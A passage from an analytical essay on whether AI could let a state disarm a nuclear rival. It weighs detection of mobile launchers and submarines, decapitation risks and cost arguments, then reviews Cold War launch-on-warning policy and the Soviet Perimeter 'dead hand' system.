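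Image recognition has advanced since 2019, and some of the weaknesses Loss described have eased. How much this helps depends on what the software has to tell apart. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 similar trucks. A program that recognizes 99% of launchers and mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers reports 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so more than nine in ten of its reports are wrong. If better AI mistakes only 0.01% of trucks for launchers, it reports just ten trucks, and analysts can check all 109 reports.

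Decoys are a harder problem because the defender designs them to match what the software looks for and can change them after the attacker has trained it. The defender can also try to corrupt the training data. In both versions of the example, the program still misses one launcher.

Once the attacker has recognized a launcher, someone has to relay its location, approve the strike and fire, and the weapon has to get there. If that takes ten minutes, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about seven kilometres of where the sensor found it. If it takes 30 minutes, the area to search is nine times as large. AI can reduce the time people spend sorting images and choosing weapons, but not the missile's flight time. The attacker could instead track the launcher until impact, but this works only if the launcher never enters a tunnel or mixes with identical vehicles.

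A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of this difficulty. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. An attacker knows where the garrisons are. Lieber and Press think China plans to move its launchers to protected sites in a crisis. The launchers would then be exposed while moving, and again on arrival if the attacker had already identified the sites.

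### Submarines

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) examined each method of finding missile submarines and concluded that the submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

Sound is still the main way to detect a submarine, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of how well American sensors would work in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The study estimated that an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at one to six kilometres, and a large array on the seabed at five to 63 kilometres. The ranges are wide because noise and the transmission of sound vary so much in the sea. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, can find quieter submarines,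 but a submarine can detect the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine.

AI could help find submarines by separating their faint sounds from background noise. Sonar faces the same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms as Schelling's warning systems. When sonar searches a large, noisy area, it has thousands or millions of chances an hour to raise a false alarm, so operators must keep its sensitivity low. Stefanick found that neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, improve performance on some of these tasks when they have enough data and engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics. The networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reached a similar conclusion. He found that, of the new technologies in the debate, only AI applied to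 listening sonar can improve detection, and he described the gains as evolutionary.

The other methods rely on the magnetism of a submarine's hull, the disturbance the submarine leaves in the water, reflected light, or drones that follow it. The table gives the limits Stefanick found.

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Magnetic sensors** | The steel hull's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | They work at about one kilometre. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so at six kilometres, the range some claim for new quantum sensors, it is 216 times weaker. |
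| **Radar satellites** | Faint traces of the wake on the sea surface | The traces fade when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. |
| **Laser satellites (lidar)** | Light reflected from an object under water | Clouds block the light, and any object of similar width produces a false contact. |
| **Underwater drones** | The submarine's sound, as they follow it | They have limited energy, their own noise interferes with listening, and they cannot signal far without revealing themselves. |

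The last limit matters because one drone cannot follow a submarine for a whole patrol and must hand over to another. Stefanick assumed that drones could signal each other across ten kilometres, which he considered generous. Covering ten million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. Cheaper manufacturing could make such a fleet affordable, but the submarine would probably still detect the drones' signals.

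Stefanick also calculated how long a search would take under assumptions that favour the attacker. In this scenario, five Russian or Chinese submarines hide in three million square kilometres of sea, each in its own fifth of the area. The United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each fifth. They travel unopposed at ten kilometres an hour and detect everything within ten kilometres. Each pair sweeps 9,600 square kilometres a day, so it covers its 600,000 square kilometres in about 63 days.

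That would be enough if the missile submarines stayed still, but they move and may slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine within t days is then roughly

1 − e^(−t/62.5)

The chance of finding any one submarine is about 62% after 60 days and 94% after 180. The chance of finding all five is about 10% after 60 days and roughly 75% after 180. American submarines patrol an area about ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

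By the same formula, the hunters would need to search about 240 times as fast to have a 90% chance of finding all five submarines within one day. AI software that doubled the range of their sonar would let them search only twice as fast.

An attacker would do better to follow each submarine from port. The Belfer Center brief notes that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Quieter submarines make this harder, and a submarine can lead its pursuer past sensors on its own country's seabed. Submarines are more vulnerable in port, where satellites can detect them, and most navies keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime.

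Stefanick argues more broadly that new technology helps the defender more than the attacker. A navy can place sensors, drones and mines more easily near its own coast than near a distant rival's, and can gather more data there to train its software. Russia has designed an underwater drone that has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres and can imitate a submarine. Generative AI could make such imitations more convincing, although a recording of a real submarine may already be good enough.

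The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) reached the more alarming conclusion that the oceans are likely to be transparent by the 2050s, using a model that its creators call inherently subjective. Stefanick is most confident about the next 20 years, so both forecasts could prove correct, and a submarine entering service today might still be in use when the oceans become transparent. Neither forecast supports McGuire's worry that submarines may become detectable within five to ten years, although McGuire, as a former official, may know of secret work that academics do not.

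### Leaders and command systems

Leaders are easier to find than submarines. In peacetime their whereabouts are often public, and Pimpale thinks every nuclear power can probably already mount a decapitation strike. AI could help an attacker track leaders after they leave their usual offices by combining intercepted messages, images and records of movement.

Killing the leaders of a major nuclear power would probably only delay retaliation, because others can take over. Pimpale's rough guess is a delay of about ten minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, allows for minutes or hours. The delay helps an attacker only if it can destroy the remaining weapons in that time. The attacker also has some reason to spare the leaders, because they could surrender or order their forces to stop.

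AI already finds flaws in software, and command systems contain a lot of old software, although many of these systems are cut off from the internet. AI Frontiers considers it unlikely that an attacker could disable a launch-on-warning system outright by hacking it, but thinks hacking could cause confusion or delay, or make leaders doubt what their screens show. A dead hand could have the same weakness because it also depends on sensors and communications that a rival might have hacked.

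Outsiders know less about command systems than about submarines or launchers, because governments hide both the systems' weaknesses and the precautions that protect them. Command systems are also where a state that fears a first strike would gain the most from automation. The case for automatic retaliation (a "dead hand") therefore rests largely on a threat to command systems that nobody can assess from public evidence.

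### Destroying every launcher

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even 99% is hard to reach, because the attacker has to find, recognize, track and hit each launcher. If each of these four steps works 99% of the time, the chance of destroying one launcher is 96% and the chance of destroying all 100 is below 2%.

These figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the attacker's software works almost perfectly nine times out of ten, but the tenth time the defender has found camouflage that defeats it. The figures below are again invented, and the average chance of destroying a launcher is 99% in both columns.

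| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of destroying each launcher** | Always 99% | 99.9% nine times in ten, 90.9% the tenth time |
| **Average number of survivors** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that none survives** | 37% | 81% |
| **Chance that five or more survive** | 0.3% | Nearly 10% |

If an attacker must destroy every launcher, shared errors more than double its chance of success compared with independent errors. But shared errors make failure more likely for an attacker whose missile defences can deal with up to four surviving launchers. That attacker would expect to fail about once in 300 attempts if errors were independent, but almost once in ten if they were shared. Better missile defences therefore make shared errors the attacker's main concern, and tests against its own decoys may never reveal them.

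### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that nobody could carry out a disarming strike today. In AI Frontiers in June 2026, he listed six things an attacker would have to do: prevent launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, do the same to the mobile launchers, destroy every silo, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argued that cost has been the obstacle, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s.

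Pimpale's measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles has the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the leading country by automating engineering, testing and paperwork, while its rivals' costs stay the same. The leader could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, better underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

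He cites as evidence the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take 21% to 22%. Both kinds of spending go mostly to office work. He adds that a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

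These figures support a large saving, but not obviously a tenfold one. Production makes up the other 31% to 51% of spending, and would remain even if AI eliminated every other cost. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production costs. Some of those are engineers' salaries and overpriced components, but some are welding, metal and fuel.

A tenfold cut would also only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example, the advantage shifts to the defender when an interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. One missile can carry several warheads and many decoys, so an interceptor that targets them after they separate has to be cheaper still.

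### Where the opposing essay disagrees

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from a more extreme forecast, in which self-improving AI puts the leading country years or even centuries ahead of its rivals in military technology. It still argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, partly for the reasons Winter-Levy and Lalwani give.

The essay casts particular doubt on missile defence. Orbiting interceptors are always moving, so only a few are close enough to reach a missile during the short time its engines burn. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a faster modern missile.

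Pimpale's longer essay proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If each missile takes 1,600 interceptors to stop, and the number needed rises in proportion, they could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s fired together, or a smaller number of modern missiles. They could deal with what was left after a very successful first strike, but not with the full Russian or Chinese arsenal. Both writers accept that defences are most useful after such a strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, so it could expect to stop about 24 warheads. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimated that between 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive a first strike.

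The writer who expects faster AI progress is also the more sceptical about disarming China, so the speed of progress does not explain their disagreement. The size of the leader's advantage, and how long it lasts, matter more. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, and estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm its rival. A rival seven months behind would have the same cheap engineering well before the leader had finished building. Pimpale's argument therefore requires the lead to grow, which he thinks could happen because laboratories may guard their secrets better and because stronger AI helps to develop its successors.

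AI may not shorten construction as much as design. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run physical experiments. Satellites and interceptors also need factories and launches. The American government estimates that its planned Golden Dome missile defence will take three years to build, an estimate the opposing essay calls generous. Better software for existing sensors would avoid this delay. It would help most against mobile launchers, for which the sensors already exist, and least against submarines, whose signals are often too weak for any sensor to pick up.

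The two writers also disagree about whether the lagging state could keep up. Pimpale concedes that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he expects an attacker with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent the next. The other writer thinks China could keep up because it has its own AI industry. Each year that an attack remained too uncertain to attempt would give China time to make its forces harder to destroy. The second view seems stronger as long as China stays within a year or so of the leader.

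There is little disagreement about other countries. The essay argues that nuclear weapons can protect a state without advanced AI only temporarily, because the state will eventually fall so far behind that a rival can coerce or disarm it. It predicts that this will happen slowly to Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal, and sooner to the smaller nuclear powers. Lieber and Press likewise expected rich countries to keep their forces safe, at some expense, and weaker countries with powerful enemies to struggle. North Korea and Pakistan therefore have more reason to be afraid than China or the United States, and they have much less money to spend on submarines.

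### Iran and the Russian bomber bases

In the 2026 war with Iran, the AI-assisted American strikes that Singer cites hit over 350 targets a day for four weeks. AI can now help a military sort through targets much faster than analysts could in 1991.

The number of targets struck does not show how many escaped, which an attacker attempting a disarming nuclear strike would need to know. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the Americans could return to targets they had missed, over days or weeks, without risking a nuclear reply. Iran continued to retaliate after strikes had killed its leaders. If an attacker took four weeks to find a nuclear-armed state's launchers, that state could fire them in the meantime.

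Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 hit Russian nuclear forces. Ukrainian agents had hidden 117 small drones in trucks and driven them close to several Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The drones struck parked aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Ukraine said pilots steered the drones remotely and AI guided some that lost their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

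The attack showed that cheap conventional weapons can destroy expensive nuclear ones far from any front line, and that a country's air defences may not detect them approaching. But finding the bombers required little AI, because they stood in the open at bases that anyone could identify in commercial satellite images. Ukraine also had many months to prepare. It aimed to damage Russia's bomber force, and the attack left Russia's silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched.

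Nuclear forces on alert would be less exposed than those bombers. Aircraft can take off or scatter to other airfields, launchers leave their garrisons, and more submarines go to sea. Silos gain the least, because their missiles still have to be launched before they are hit. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind, although the attacker's preparations could spoil the surprise.

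The lesson of Ukraine's attack therefore applies best to forces sitting at their bases. A government can respond by building shelters, guarding its bases better and keeping more of its weapons dispersed. It can also keep its missiles ready to fire at shorter notice, but that would not stop drones launched from a truck outside the fence.

### Real and feared vulnerability

The public evidence suggests that silo-based missiles are vulnerable unless they are launched before the attacking warheads arrive, that mobile launchers are safer once they disperse but less safe than they were in 1991, and that submarines at sea are very hard to find. There is little reason in this evidence to think that AI will soon let anyone disarm Russia, China or the United States, though a government may still fear that it will.

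The same sensors can look like a threat to one side and a defense to the other. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese network reaching from the seabed to space that threatens American and allied submarines' ability to hide. Stefanick discusses Chinese seabed sensors mainly as protection for China's own missile submarines against American hunters. Both descriptions may be accurate, because sensors that detect intruders near Hainan could also detect American missile submarines if China placed enough of them farther out.

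Even research can cause alarm. Chinese scientists planned a satellite called Guanlan to study the upper ocean with lasers, and described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean." Some Western analysts worried that it could track American submarines. Stefanick points out that tracking submarines would require more frequent passes and finer detail than measuring the optical properties of seawater.

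Studies that find hidden forces safe offer only limited reassurance, because concealment can fail suddenly. A silo becomes gradually more vulnerable as missiles improve, and its owner can estimate by how much. But Lieber and Press warn that a hidden force could go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight if a rival learned how to find it, and that its owner might not know. A planner who thinks such a discovery very unlikely still cannot rule it out, and years without an attack would not prove that the force was still hidden.

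The fear could change policy well before the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes are finished. He expects governments that come to believe in the threat to enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning.

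## How the Cold War powers answered the fear of a disarming strike

The United States and the Soviet Union each spent decades fearing that the other could destroy most of its nuclear weapons, or kill its leaders, in one attack. Their responses are the best available evidence on whether such fear leads to automation. But this evidence covers only two countries, and the Soviet half consists mostly of what retired officials told interviewers after the Cold War.

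### Wohlstetter and the American bombers

In 1958, many Western commentators thought that a surprise nuclear attack would be suicidal, because even a few surviving bombers could punish the attacker. Wohlstetter (1958), at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that no bombers might survive. He used a journalist's example in which the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States had ten bombers. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

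Surviving a first strike was only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker could look for the weakest of the six and choose when to strike.

Wohlstetter disagreed with the many commentators who took comfort in the uncertainty of a nuclear attack. He argued that American uncertainty about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Soviet planners, who knew how accurate their missiles were. Likewise, a state's uncertainty about how well a rival's AI can find its launchers would not deter a rival that knows how well its AI can find them.

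Wohlstetter thought no single remedy would be enough. In 1956 American bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, or about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though many people believed a third of the bombers were always in the air. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a new base cost far more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it. He also warned that decentralizing control to help forces survive would make accidents more likely.

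The United States tried several remedies at once. Polaris missile submarines began patrols in 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles entered their silos in 1962. Armed B-52s flew around the clock until January 1968, when one crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board, two years after a similar accident over Spain. Hays recounts that Eisenhower's worry about a "nuclear Pearl Harbor" also led to new warning networks. One of them, SAGE, used computers to combine radar reports on approaching bombers and to direct air defences, but it did not order retaliation.

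Better protection made some officials less interested in launching quickly. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to deploy infrared warning satellites, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. According to a witness cited by the National Security Archive, McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would expect a rich country to behave this way.

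### Orders for a country without a president

Even if missiles in submarines and silos survived an attack, someone had to be able to order retaliation if the president was dead. In 1957, President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if an attack left no time to reach him, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. In 1961, President Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the arrangement in place.

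According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response against one country and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack. People would have carried out every step of the old instructions, but they would have had little to decide. Keeping a human in the loop adds safety only if that person has the authority and information to refuse.

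From 1961, the Air Force also kept a general airborne at all times in a command aircraft that could take over if the headquarters on the ground stopped responding. Later, it fitted a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters that could broadcast launch orders to the rest of the force from high above the country, though a person still had to launch those missiles.

Fearing decapitation, the United States increased the number of people who could order a nuclear launch and the number of ways to send the order. It accepted the risk that a commander would launch by mistake or without authorization, and it never built a system that could order retaliation after a decapitating strike without a human decision.

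### What Moscow feared

The Soviet Union had more reason to worry about its missiles. In the 1960s, they took five or six hours to fuel and arm, so it could not use them to retaliate once an attack was under way. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the Soviet General Staff, said the strategy at the time was to pre-empt. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had missiles that could launch within a minute or two, which made retaliation a realistic alternative and reduced the pressure to strike first.

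At a command exercise in 1972, briefers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to press a button, according to a general whose account appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

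American weapons were also becoming more accurate. Missiles with several warheads threatened Soviet silos, and the United States was developing Trident II, a submarine missile that would threaten them too. American submarines trailed Soviet ones at sea, and Soviet officers doubted that launch orders would reach their own submarines after an attack. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. He said Moscow's basic posture was therefore still pre-emption. Danilevich denied that the General Staff had ever seriously considered a first strike.

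In 1980, press accounts of a new American directive on nuclear strategy suggested that the United States would target the Soviet leadership early in a war. Late in 1983, the first of 108 Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany. Soviet officials thought the missiles could hit Moscow in about ten minutes or less, although the United States said Moscow was out of range. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, reasoned that the Pershings could only be meant for the leaders, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He also feared that in a war NATO would have to fire them quickly or lose them to advancing Soviet troops.

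NATO had deployed the Pershings in response to the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Europe. Kataev later called the decision to deploy the SS-20 in Europe thoughtless for that reason. By deploying it, Moscow had made its own leaders easier to kill, much as Jervis's theory would predict.

Soviet officials differed in how much they feared a first strike. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the control systems of the Soviet rocket forces, said he had firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was willing to strike first. Kataev's department organized night shifts in the early 1980s because it thought the country was in a pre-war period. But Danilevich said that by 1981 the General Staff had noticed NATO growing more cautious about nuclear weapons and thought a war in Europe might stay conventional throughout.

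### RYaN and its computer model

In 1981, the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. They called it RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack." Officers abroad received lists of things to watch, such as how many windows were lit at night in defence ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, Moscow also wanted to know whether the price paid to blood donors had risen, although British donors were unpaid.

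A computer model supported the programme. A 1990 report for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described its database of about 40,000 weighted items covering military, economic and political strength. The model reportedly set American power at 100 and measured Soviet power against it. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984, the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

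The score was the wrong measure of the danger of a first strike because it could fall when the Soviet economy stagnated, even if no more Soviet missiles had become vulnerable. The model was also based on the assumption that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead, which no amount of data could test.

RYaN's reports also tended to confirm the fear that had produced them. Gordievsky recalled that officers in London passed on alarming signs that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Those reports then led headquarters to ask for more. Processing the reports by computer made the officials' bias look like measurement. Kataev saw a similar habit in the arms industry, where officials skewed intelligence estimates towards the greatest possible threat before the estimates reached the leaders.

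Historians disagree about how close the 1983 war scare came to war. RYaN was not connected to the missiles and could only advise. Korobushin dated the first version of the command system to 1977, before RYaN began and before NATO decided to deploy the Pershings. Neither can therefore explain why the Soviet Union started work on a dead hand, although the Pershings gave Moscow a reason to finish it.

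### Launch on warning in Washington and Moscow

McNamara's confidence in silos did not last, because Soviet missiles were also improving. In 1970, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze saw three possible responses for the United States: acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning or move its missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but conceded that vulnerable silos might force the country into it.

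Unreliable warnings were a large part of the problem. A 1969 White House paper reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false. A new satellite was expected to do much better, with perhaps one false alarm a year. But an automated system that launched missiles on that satellite's signal alone would have launched them falsely more than 100 times as often as the insecure state in the earlier example could accept.

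Military planners liked the option more than civilians did. In 1968, Strategic Air Command concluded that it was the best military answer to a feared Soviet tactic, exploding submarine-launched warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from launching. But the planners judged it politically unacceptable. As President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown supported adding the option to the war plan because he thought it would make an attack on the silos look unattractive.

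William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued in 1979 for removing the option to launch on warning. He doubted that sensors could establish that the silos were under attack, and noted that the American missiles would land on empty Soviet silos. Under President Reagan's deliberately vague directive, the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner," but would leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it might do.

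By then, the United States had submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find, but it still adopted a faster launch option because another part of its nuclear force was vulnerable. The submarines gave it a secure second strike, which let officials treat launching early as a choice but did not remove the pressure to do so.

Soviet officers had less time. Hines and Mishulovich's *Summary of Interview* records Korobushin's figures. Satellites could detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat it as confirmed until radar had plotted the missiles' course, with about 14 minutes left. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles had less than three minutes to climb away. The same procedure could not save the leaders from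 a Pershing, whose whole flight might last ten minutes.

Analysts still disagree about whether Moscow would have launched before the first explosion. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied both command systems, argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet posture as the sensors improved. The Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev told PBS that it was unavoidable because orders might not get through after missiles hit the country.

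Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the commission that ran the Soviet arms industry, insisted that the leadership would always have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. By his account, a warning led first to a preliminary command, which readied the forces and permitted officers to retaliate if certain conditions were later met. Part of the disagreement is about the Russian term often translated as "launch on warning", which, according to Khromov, meant a launch after the first warheads had landed but before the rest arrived.

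### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case a first strike left nobody to order retaliation. No official description has been published, but the main accounts agree on most of its operating sequence.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. It stays off in peacetime, which was Korobushin's answer when the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it.
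2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, including flashes of light, ground shock, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. If they find them, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If the links are active, it does nothing, because someone is still alive to decide.
4. If the General Staff is silent, the power to launch passes to duty officers in a bunker. An excerpt in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* notes that they would rank far below the commanders who normally handle such orders.
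5. If the officers go ahead, command rockets take off. They carry transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles as they fly.

The command rockets stood in special silos, which Korobushin said could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet silos. These silos were only slightly stronger than the one in Lieber and Press's calculations, so a single accurate warhead might have destroyed one. The designers therefore needed several rockets, and Korobushin said the system would launch several.

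Perimeter needed real explosions before it could fire, so a satellite error like the one of September 1983 could not have set it off. The greater danger was that, during a crisis with the system switched on, a single nuclear explosion, perhaps from an accident or a limited strike, might coincide with a breakdown in communications. The officers would then have to judge whether the country's leaders were dead or only out of contact.

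### Whether anyone built a fully automatic version

The witnesses disagree about the officers in the bunker. Some described a system that would have launched without them.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| **Korobushin, 1992** | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | An automatic system exists and nobody needs to push a button, but it is switched on only in a crisis. |
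| **Danilevich, 1992** | General Staff planner | Command rockets exist. The General Staff considered a fully automatic system but rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. |
| **Kataev, 1993** | Central Committee adviser | The leadership could release control to automatic triggers, which would launch the command rockets. The rockets were operational by the early 1980s. |
| **Surikov, 1993** | Missile specialist | He and his staff designed the automatic trigger. His institute's director and a party secretary approved it, but the head of the General Staff rejected it. |

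Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's. Korobushin had told the same interviewer nine months earlier that the system was in place. Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized" and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, had rejected the design on Korobushin's own advice.

Danilevich was not entirely clear either. In Hines and colleagues' account, he described a rocket that would signal the remaining missiles after sensors had registered a massive hit, which sounds automatic. When the interviewer objected that someone had to push a button in the American system, he agreed, but did not make clear whether he meant the Soviet system as well. He said only later in the conversation that the General Staff had rejected full automation.

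The journalist David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* supports the view that the Soviet Union planned an automatic system and then decided against it. In his account, the replacement leaves the decision to three officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* says the replacement was introduced in 1985. Blair, who brought the system to public attention in 1993, also described a human crew.

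That version is the most likely. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and the date fits, because Akhromeev took over the General Staff in September 1984. Korobushin and Kataev may have been describing the automatic design as if it had entered service, or they may have been describing a mode that engineers had installed but commanders had decided not to use. But both men held senior posts, and Korobushin had run the control systems, so their accounts still count as evidence. Horowitz notes that experts still dispute how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

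Soviet commanders considered full automation for two reasons. Hoffman emphasizes their fear of decapitation. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of his book, they also worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, which supports McGuire's claim that Moscow distrusted its own people. If so, the retreat to a human crew is more striking, because it restored the weakness the computer was meant to remove.

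### The argument that a dead hand buys time

Some of the people who worked on Perimeter thought it made nuclear war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket officer who helped develop the command system, argued that it meant leaders did not have to act on an uncertain warning. A leader who saw missiles on a screen could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen and he could switch it off. If it was real, the country would retaliate even if he was dead.

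Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader rates the harm of launching on a false alarm at 100 and the harm of failing to retaliate against a real attack at 30, which is lower because retaliation cannot save his country. Without Perimeter, he should launch only if he is more than 77% sure that the attack is real. If he thinks Perimeter would succeed in retaliating three times out of four, that threshold rises to 93%.

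The benefit comes from waiting for explosions and guaranteeing a launch order afterwards, neither of which requires the launch itself to be automatic. A crew that would probably launch gives the leader almost as much time as a computer that certainly would, and the crew can still stop a mistake.

It is harder to show that Perimeter had this effect, and nobody has produced a record of a Soviet leader who held back because of it. Korobushin said his main objective had been a force that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and the rocket forces kept their missiles at 60 seconds' readiness. Those who thought launch on warning essential would still have wanted that option with Perimeter in place, since Perimeter could not launch missiles that an attack had already destroyed. If Khromov is right that Moscow would have waited for explosions anyway, something like Perimeter made waiting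 tolerable, but if Blair is right, it was a backup in case a faster plan failed.

The Soviet Union told its own leaders about Perimeter but did not announce it to the United States, so the system could not deter an American president who did not know about it. Moscow tried to make retaliation look certain in other ways. Danilevich said that officials loudly promised a full nuclear response to even a single American weapon, but that in a real war the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

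Korobushin remarked that Perimeter would have made the American plan to target Soviet leaders futile. Because Perimeter was secret, Washington could not take this into account. It kept preparing to attack the leadership, which frightened Moscow further. Disclosing the system might have weakened the case for decapitation, but it would also have prompted American planners to look for the bunker and the command rockets. The Soviet Union chose secrecy to protect the system, and governments that build a dead hand out of fear will often face the same choice.

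### How far fear led to automation

The Soviet Union had less confidence in its second strike than the United States did, and it automated retaliation further, as one would expect from Horowitz's argument. Soviet leaders worried about their silos, their submarines' communications and their own survival. The Americans relied on airborne generals and advance instructions. But Soviet leaders' distrust of their operators could have produced the same difference, and two cases are too few to separate the causes.

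Domestic politics also shaped the Soviet response. In the 1960s, Soviet designers proposed mobile missiles as a safer answer to American accuracy, but Defence Minister Andrei Grechko rejected the rail version. Kataev estimated that this delayed it by ten to twelve years. In the meantime, the country still depended on silo-based missiles that it would have to launch quickly if attacked.

Danilevich said in 1992 that Moscow had replaced the idea of full automation with mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy practically could not destroy, and with several command centres that could each send the launch order. He thought a tenth of the original force would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend a similar approach, although Moscow adopted it in addition to Perimeter.

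Neither government is known to have let a machine make the final decision to launch, even when it was most afraid. The Soviet decision may have been close. If Surikov's account is correct, a missile institute and the party secretary for military industry had already backed the automatic trigger, and it was rejected because one general advised a marshal against it.

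## How states are answering that fear now

Outsiders know less about today's nuclear decisions than about those of the Cold War. Few Chinese or North Korean planners have explained their decisions to foreign interviewers, so analysts rely on laws, satellite images, official statements and the intelligence reports of rival governments. They can often tell from these sources what a state has changed, but can rarely be sure why.

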